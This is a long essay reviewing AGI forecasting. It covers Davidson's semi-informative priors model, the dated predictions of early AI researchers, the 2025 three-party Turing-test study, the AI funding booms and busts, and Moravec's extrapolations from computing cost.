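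The choice of N matters much more, and he based it on four reference classes. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then lowered his estimate because the list left out failures. This gave a first-trial probability of about 1/300, or a 25 per cent chance of AGI within a century. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested a value below 1/130. Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 suggested one below 1/100, since a higher value would predict implausibly many breakthroughs per decade. He had the best data on famous mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which are solved in a given year, but he thought that, of the four classes, this one least resembled building AGI.

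He called all four arguments weak. His preferred range was 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. A forecaster who modeled her forecast on immortality would choose a far larger N, and nothing in the formula would show that her choice was wrong.

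With N = 300, v = 1 and n = 64, E(p), the chance of success in the next year, is 1/364, or about 0.27 per cent. Each further failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance of sixteen more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which is 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. In general, when v is 1, the chance of success in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m).

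Now suppose that AGI in Davidson's sense still does not exist after 70 years. The chance that it arrives in the next ten is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 per cent. The figure has dropped mainly because 2036 is six years closer. The six extra failures made very little difference, since the chance over the next sixteen years is still about 4.2 per cent.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting each year as one trial ignores how many people worked on AI that year. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial, a 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years and a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation (compute) used to develop any AI system. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort needed. His results for the chance of AGI by 2036 were as follows.

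| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The middle row is higher than the top one because AI has grown unusually fast. Davidson took 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014, as the normal rate for a field, and estimated that AI was growing at 11 per cent. Trials then come about two and a half times as fast, so the sixteen years to 2036 count as about 40 years of normal research, and the 64 years of failure count as about 159. The extra future trials raise the chance by more than the extra failures lower it, so the formula now gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent.

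Compute was growing faster still. Davidson assumed that its price would fall a hundredfold by 2036, while spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. Together, these changes would double the compute used in the largest run about 11 to 21 times. He treated five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of total research, and at the normal pace total research takes about sixteen years to double. The years to 2036 would then count as roughly 37 to 70 years at that pace, giving a 7 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 13 per cent with the higher.

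Davidson reached the 15 per cent in the table by averaging these results with others based on biology. For one of the biology-based results, he assumed that AGI could not be built until developers could use as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. They passed that point only shortly before 2020, so the calculation leaves out nearly all the earlier years of failure. He acknowledged that estimates like this depart from the spirit of his method, because they rely on claims about what AGI requires. This makes the bottom row less useful as a forecast from effort alone.

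For his overall estimate, he gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights because AGI had not yet been built. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. More cautious and more aggressive inputs gave from 1 to 18 per cent by 2036. He set the weights by intuition, and said that no figure in the report was meaningful beyond its first digit.

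### How much the years of failure matter

Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against building it soon. His formula shows why. The table below uses yearly trials with v = 1 and compares the chance of AGI within the next sixteen years as of 1956 with the same chance after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | Chance within 16 years, seen from 1956 | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failures |
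|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/10 | 64% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures count heavily against the forecast of someone who expected AGI within a few years of the Dartmouth workshop. They hardly affect the forecast of someone who thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries, because she expected 64 years to pass without it. If she now gives AGI a 1.5 per cent chance by 2036, she cannot cite the decades of failure as her reason, because her figure was almost as low before they happened.

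The estimate also depends on when the count of failures begins. People have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, so a count could begin in 5000 BC and include thousands of failed years instead of 64. If every year counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2 per cent. But equal weighting assumes that an ancient Egyptian was as likely to build AGI in a given year as a modern laboratory is. When Davidson weighted each year by its population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 together counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones. With those weights, even a forecaster who began with Laplace's 50 per cent would put the chance by 2036 at 5 to 7 per cent.

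Past failures can lower a forecast further if AGI may be impossible. Suppose a forecaster initially gives impossibility a 20 per cent chance and uses Laplace's rule for the rest. Under that rule, the chance of 64 years without AGI was only 1 in 65, so she should now be about 94 per cent sure that AGI is impossible, and her forecast for 2036 falls to about 1 per cent. If she instead starts with a lower first-trial probability of 1/100, her belief in impossibility rises only to 29 per cent and her forecast is 6.3 per cent, so being less hopeful in 1956 leaves her with a higher forecast for 2036.

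### Objections and replies

AGI will presumably need many advances that build on each other, so it was less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson's basic model instead assumes the same chance of success each year, which makes the first year the most likely arrival date. He discussed this objection at most length in his reply to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He also built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, and adjusted them to keep the same chance of success in the first century. With 100 achievements, the central yearly figure rose from 4.2 to 6.9 per cent, because the model moved probability from the early years, which are now past, to later ones.

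This reply works only because the model contains no information about how many achievements are still missing. If we add that three unrelated achievements are missing, and that researchers have tried and failed to reach each of them for 64 years, even Laplace's rule gives just a 0.8 per cent chance by 2036 instead of 20 per cent. Davidson thought it very unrealistic to treat the achievements as completely unrelated, because this would mean that researchers who had solved 997 problems out of 1,000 had learned nothing about the last three. Still, one fact about the state of the research can change the forecast more than all the adjustments to the formula.

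Another objection is that the method gives too much probability to far-fetched events, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replied that such events call for different inputs, because no serious scientific field is pursuing them and most experts do not consider them feasible. This answers the objection, but it means the result depends mostly on the judgment of the person who chooses the inputs. Epoch AI likewise notes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

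The method is also insensitive to how AGI is defined. Davidson conceded that his judgements about vague reference classes would probably stay the same if he made the target slightly easier or harder. This is a serious weakness because definitions of AGI differ so much. He also conceded that he might have chosen his range for the first-trial probability partly because he knew that AGI had not arrived by 2020. In that case, he counted the past failures to build AGI twice, and the probabilities he forecast are too low.

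Davidson's method deliberately leaves out most of the evidence that people argue about. He asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and were told only, each year, how much effort had been spent and that AGI did not yet exist. This person would not know that machines had learned to play chess or translate. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy lists questions they could not consider, such as which problems remain unsolved and how capable the best systems are compared with AGI. They would also not know current capability trends or what AI researchers expect.

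Davidson meant his forecast as a starting point, to be raised or lowered in light of other evidence, and he tried one such adjustment himself. In 2021 many people thought that the systems of the day were too limited for AGI to arrive within five years. When he assumed that it would not exist by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8 to 4.6 per cent. Assuming instead that researchers were already close would have raised the estimate, but counting years or researchers could not show whether they were close.

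## What the founders of AI predicted, 1950 to 1973

In the 1950s, the founders of AI had hardly any years of failure to count, but they knew the first programs well because they had written many of them. They were in nearly the opposite position to Davidson's isolated forecaster, who knew nothing about what machines could do. Several founders published forecasts, which later writers have usually quoted a sentence at a time. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the originals for Open Philanthropy, concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and found that people commonly exaggerate what some of the best-known forecasts claimed.

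Alan Turing and I. J. Good were British mathematicians who had worked as codebreakers. Marvin Minsky helped organise the Dartmouth workshop. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the earliest AI programs, and Simon later won the Nobel Prize in economics. The table converts their deadlines into calendar years, taking a generation to be 25 to 30 years.

| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | What happened |
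|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer that an average interrogator identifies correctly at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Language models did this in an experiment published in 2025 |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | A "significant advance" on at least one problem of machine intelligence | Summer 1956 | The workshop fell short of its organiser's expectations |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
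| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Not by the deadline |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines are technically able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not by the deadline |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | His lifetime | Not by his death in 2016 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | 1992 to 1997 | Not by the deadline |
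| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Not by the deadline |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Not by the deadline |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far more intelligent than any person, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Not by the deadline |
| Good, 1970 | The same machine | 1984 to 2004 | Not by the deadline |

### Turing's fifty years

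In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and has to work out which is which. The computer may lie or deliberately get a sum wrong. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

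*Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure belongs to a prediction separate from Turing's criterion for success. People often mistake it for the pass mark of what we now call the Turing test. The criterion compared the computer with a man who plays the same game by pretending to be a woman. The computer does well if interrogators are wrong as often with it as with the man.

Turing based his forecast on a rough calculation. He put the brain's storage at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, favoured the lower end, and thought that higher thinking used only a small fraction of it. He would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already build a store of 10^7 digits, and the parts of their machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The main problem was therefore writing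 the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years could write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 10^9, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He hoped for a quicker way, and suggested building a simple machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view and offered it as a conjecture that might suggest useful research. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 (Newman, Turing and colleagues, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*), he gave a much later date for a harder version of the game. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This is compatible with his earlier forecast if he was now thinking of longer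 and tougher questioning. He may also have grown more cautious, as a BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected.

### The Turing-test experiment of 2025

By 2023 language models could fool many people in a simpler game, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games. Real people passed in 66 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22 per cent. In another such game, with two-minute chats and over 1.5 million players, people talking to a machine recognised it only 60 per cent of the time.

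Turing's three-way game is probably harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid studies. In each game, the interrogator typed to a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages. Some models had only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the AI system as the human at these rates.

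| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Turing's forecast required interrogators to mistake the machine for a human only 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that overall even without a persona, although both just missed it with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard for passing, which required that interrogators do no better than guessing. Both models reliably met it with the persona, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people.

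Turing's date was therefore about 25 years too early, and his estimate of storage was much too low. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so even at one binary digit per number it would need about 400 times the storage he allowed. His idea of teaching a machine instead of writing out everything it knows turned out better, since language models learn from examples of text.

The result is weak evidence about general intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, so trained interrogators might have identified the models more often. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, which Turing may have expected to depend mainly on intelligence.

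### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was more modest than its reputation. It proposed that ten people spend two months studying how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in a single summer, but they gave no date for human-level intelligence. Like Turing, they believed that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of it.

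Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, consider the proposal a plausible forecast that was badly wrong. In their view, it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955. Its four authors included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer. They divided the problem into parts and knew that trying every possible answer was too slow. They were also used to solving complex problems by building a simple model and improving it until it worked. Armstrong and colleagues infer that the four expected the same method to work for intelligence.

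A reader in 1955 still had reasons for doubt. Philosophers had long described how subtle the human mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have come from the easiest problems. The IBM 701 had a memory of 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the organisers' central mistake was to assume that if they could capture part of an everyday concept in a formal model, they could capture all of it.

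Armstrong and colleagues called the prediction "wildly inaccurate", which describes what the workshop's organisers hoped for better than what they wrote. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". But the written prediction was of an advance on at least one of several problems, which is so loose that it is hard to prove they missed it.

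### Simon's ten years and twenty years

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of an after-dinner address that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

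Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence for these claims. Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs had learned to tell the letter O from A, designed small electric motors and played a fair game of checkers. A computer in Illinois composed music. Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", which makes his ten-year deadlines look bolder.

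The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, so the win took forty years instead of ten. The music prediction is harder to judge because Simon did not say which critics would have to agree, and he said a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music interesting. Simon's broadest claim was that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he set no date, so nobody can say it was too early.

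Three years later, in 1960, he did set one, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this sentence without the passage around it, in which Simon asked which jobs people would still have in 1980. His answer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people and machines will each do the work they are relatively best at. Suppose a machine is ten times as productive as a clerk but only twice as productive as a digger driver. While machines are scarce, their owners will use them for clerical work, and the driver will keep his job although a machine could do it better. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved working on rough ground, serving customers face to face or solving some kinds of unusual problem.

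Because of this passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. He is right about HLMI as later surveys define it, since if machines did every task more cheaply than people, people would keep none of those jobs for economic reasons. But the passage does not weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. Comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything, and Simon wrote that "technologically" they would be able to do any human work, which they plainly could not by 1980.

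### Minsky and the quotation in *Life*

Minsky was 33 when he said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This was very optimistic, but the word "may" meant that the forecast could not fail outright. He dropped that caution in 1967. By then machines could play games and learn to play them, solve abstract mathematical problems and handle some ordinary language, and Minsky was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond them. This forecast was too early, and it was also overconfident because he said he was convinced of it.

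The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky comes from an article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine in November 1970. Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine as intelligent as an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would reach the level of genius a few months later. Darrach added that other researchers found this a little hopeful and commonly said they would need 15 years.

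Minsky vehemently denied the quotation as soon as he saw it, wrote a long rebuttal, and told an interviewer in the 1990s that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described watching the Stanford robot Shakey hurry from office to office, but Raphael said nobody demonstrated anything for him, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit.

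Darrach made other errors that can be confirmed without relying on anyone's memory. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely make its way down a straight corridor.

The quotation is therefore too unreliable to count as a forecast, and what Minsky believed in 1970 is still unclear. He later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or of Minsky agreeing before 1981. Minsky's 1967 statement is genuine, and it is already a clear example of a failed forecast.

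### Good's moving date

Good published four forecasts in eleven years, and he sometimes put a range around his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. This assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He thought a good enough machine, perhaps costing $100 million, could design a better one. He expected an "explosion" of progress to follow, after which people would no longer need to work.

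In 1962 Good gave the year 1978 and a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of which our ancestors spent in human form, and concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. Even if Good was right about which stage is hardest, his argument includes no estimate of how long the lizard stage would take, so the 1978 date must have come from somewhere else.

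In 1965 I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He thought it would probably appear before the end of the century. In 1970 he estimated that it would arrive in 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Good's central date had moved from 1979 to 1994, and his expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24. His definition had become more demanding, which may explain some of the shift. Pushing the date back was also reasonable after a decade of disappointing progress. But his ranges stayed narrow, and neither contained the correct date. He did not say how much probability he placed outside them, so we cannot tell exactly how overconfident he was.

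### Why the optimism seemed reasonable

People judged how hard a task would be for a computer by how hard it was for them. Complicated arithmetic had been skilled work, and computers had become much better at it than any human. Proving theorems and playing chess also seemed to require high intelligence, and programs had started to do both. Nobody had good evidence that understanding an ordinary English sentence, which a child can do, would be harder for a computer than proving a theorem in logic. Researchers only later recognised that seeing and moving take far more computation than abstract reasoning, a finding now called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

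Chess had a special place in this reasoning because many early researchers believed, as Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983, that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. Researchers could then look for those principles in any activity requiring intelligence and apply them elsewhere. Many brilliant chess players are unremarkable at other things, and many brilliant people play chess badly, which was some evidence against this belief even then. Turing had been less certain. He suggested starting with chess or with teaching a machine with good sense organs to speak English, and recommended trying both.

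The pace of progress also encouraged the founders. Minsky said in 1961 that the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two or three years before. The computer was the same, so the improvement must have come from better programs. He thought a 704 with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A smartphone of 2015 was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Turing and the Dartmouth organisers had recognised that machines might also need to improve, but they considered programming the main obstacle, and programming seemed to be advancing fast.

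### Those who expected a longer wait

Very few early AI publications discussed how soon machines would match human intelligence. The famous forecasts therefore come from a few researchers, and Muehlhauser suggests that their more sceptical colleagues may have had less reason to write about the subject.

In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote about when machines might match human intelligence, though he was mainly interested in people and computers working together, with people setting the goals and computers doing the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but acknowledged the uncertainty by adding that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

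Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he was stressing how different computers were from brains. He argued that a computer can in principle imitate any other machine, but only if someone can describe that machine in complete detail, which nobody could do for the brain. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, describable function. Modern neural networks fit this description well, although they run on conventional digital hardware.

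Two years later Shannon predicted remarkable advances in problem-solving programs over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells unless brain science made a breakthrough. He thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". But he also warned that forecasters tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are more often too conservative than too optimistic.

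Optimistic experts did not always persuade outsiders. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers. At a discussion in 1961, McCarthy told him that his general picture of them was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a human, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

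Some critics made poor arguments. The librarian Mortimer Taube claimed in 1961 that machine intelligence conflicted with Gödel's theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful and consistent system of logic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He did not explain why the theorem would limit machines but not brains.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) was the most substantial criticism of the period. Besides attacking first-step thinking, Dreyfus explained why he expected existing programs to stall. People use context to interpret ambiguous sentences, and they recognise objects through unconscious processes. Programs that followed explicit rules had no good substitute for either ability. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that good chess programs were still a long way off. Armstrong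 and colleagues credit him with being right for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity.

Dreyfus was wrong to treat these difficulties as permanent limits. He suggested that computers might be close to the most they could do, that researchers could do nothing "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that the long-run answer was non-digital machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best chess players, translated most texts at least understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues rely on wordplay. He did not foresee that researchers would develop new methods for the problems he had identified.

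Muehlhauser is more forgiving. He argues from other parts of the report that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. On that reading, most of Dreyfus's criticisms hold up well. Armstrong and colleagues think the text strongly suggests a limit on AI progress itself. Dreyfus's recommendation to turn to non-digital machines supports their reading, because if he had objected only to existing programs, he could have recommended different ones.

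A sensible reader in 1965 might still have rejected Dreyfus's whole report, because he was a philosopher with no background in computing who contradicted and ridiculed the leading experts. Few in the AI community responded, and those who did often misrepresented him. Muehlhauser guesses that with more than forty hours of study he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after reading Dreyfus, but he admits he cannot know this because he has seen how the next fifty years turned out.

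### The reports of 1966 and 1973

Machine translation was the first large area where an official review compared promises with results. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. The government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Bar-Hillel had argued much the same seven years earlier, and in 1963 Shannon had also called the results mediocre and said that really good translation would need some notion of meaning.

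In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI research in Britain, and the government used it as the basis for ending support at all but two universities. American military funding for AI fell at about the same time. Funding for neural networks had already dwindled after 1969, when Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published their proof of what the simplest networks could not do.

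These reviews were better evidence about the methods of the time than about the date of AGI. The founders had expected to extend programs that worked on small, carefully simplified problems to real ones. By the early 1970s researchers had tried this repeatedly and mostly failed. That was a good reason to abandon forecasts such as Simon's deadline of 1980, but it could not show how long a different method would take.

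Researchers also changed their minds gradually, through their own work. In a survey in 1972, a year before Lighthill's report, more than two-fifths of the computer scientists already thought human-level machines were over fifty years away. But when Danny Hillis visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a student in 1974, he found it in "explosive growth". When he joined it a few years later, the problems looked harder and the impressive demonstrations had turned out to be only demonstrations. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell increasingly worked on the limitations that kept his early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. After about 1973, few experts still discussed human-level machines arriving within a few decades.

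## Predictions after 1973, from expert systems to today's deadlines

Muehlhauser found few dated forecasts of human-level machines from the two decades after 1973, which suggests that not every generation of AI researchers expected them soon. The collection of published forecasts he examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two from Hans Moravec and one from the AI researcher David Waltz. Some of the older researchers, who had seen the founders' deadlines pass, later warned younger colleagues not to repeat the mistake. In 1977, McCarthy gave a reporter an estimate of "five to 500 years". He said that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first.

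### The boom in expert systems

AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, worked out which parts a customer's new computer needed. By 1986 it was saving its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

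Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about selling such programs and had little to do with HLMI, although he calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 *Fortune* article, for example, opened with the question of whether researchers were close to giving computers genuine intelligence, but the rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Patrick Winston, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried in the article that a fad would raise "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment, as had happened before.

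Expert systems disappointed their buyers, and a bust followed. The bust was a product failure rather than another failed prediction of AGI, because few people in the business had predicted AGI.

### The Fifth Generation project

The hardest case for Muehlhauser's reading is Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme announced in October 1981. According to *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), the project's computers would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and "otherwise behave in ways we have always considered the exclusive province of human reason". These goals, set for the 1990s, go well beyond configuring computers, but they don't amount to a forecast of AGI.

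Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* that the project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and had around 100 young engineers on its staff. The New York Times wrote in June 1992 that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the project, said that critics had called it reckless at the start and now complained that it had not achieved grand goals.

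The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro judged the project more kindly the same month. Shapiro (1992) reread his own account from ten years earlier, in which he described the project's aim as developing integrated hardware and software for the main computer applications of the coming decade. He considered that aim fully achieved. He conceded that the project had not proved its approach superior and that commercial uses were not well under way, though its supporters had hoped they would be. The verdicts differ largely because Shapiro held the project to the aim he had recorded rather than to the machines that Feigenbaum and McCorduck described, which it failed to build.

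### What researchers said to each other in 1984

At the main American AI conference of 1984, a panel discussed whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Fifth Generation and every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think it likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself to prevent it.

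Another speaker, Roger Schank, remembered a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he now wondered whether fifty would be enough. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University said he had met people with a science-fiction view of computers, but when he asked how a program could help in their own work, none expected it to replace them within weeks. He was often more hopeful about a proposed system than the people who might pay for it.

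Some of the panel's recollections suggest otherwise. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled that only five years earlier, AI people had gone around saying they were going to "clone the human mind", which had scared him. Schank described a property developer who believed that expert systems already contained everything a person knows. A collection of published dates would not record such hopes. Muehlhauser also found several forecasts missing from the collection, and he suspects that more reading would turn up others. His evidence therefore supports the claim that few experts published medium-term forecasts of HLMI after 1973, but it is weaker evidence about what they privately hoped.

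Part of the gloomy scenario soon came true. In *AI* (1988), a column for a manufacturing magazine, Brooks wrote that the expert-systems bust had begun and entrepreneurs were already writing business plans for neural networks. He noticed that old-timers who had been through an earlier neural-network boom in the 1960s were less excited than the newcomers.

### Dates from the price of computing

All three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992 extrapolated computer power, and none had much to do with expert systems. Grace (2015) listed the four numbers this method needs: how much computing the brain does, what computing costs, how fast that cost is falling, and how much anyone would pay for a machine equal to a brain.

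Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its job well. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's work would need to carry out about a billion instructions a second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

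He then asked when a machine that fast would cost about $1,000, cheap enough to do work that people already do. The computing power a dollar could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He extended the trend and arrived at the 2020s.

Suppose, as a round figure, that $1,000 bought a billion instructions a second in 1998. To match the brain, the same money would have to buy 100,000 times as much computing, which takes about 16.6 doublings. That would happen in about 2015 if the price of computing halved every year, in 2023 if it halved every 18 months, and in 2031 if it halved every two years. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was wrong by a factor of 100, the date at the middle rate would move by only ten years, because 100 is fewer than seven doublings.

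His own dates nevertheless moved a long way. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave this history of them.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | Effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
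| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) suggested that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". Moravec had compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, and found the computer 1.6 million times too slow. His early dates depended on billions of dollars that nobody spent, so quoting the date alone misleadingly groups him with Simon and Minsky. Much of the delay in his later predictions came from waiting until ordinary buyers could afford the machine, and the rest came from raising his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold.

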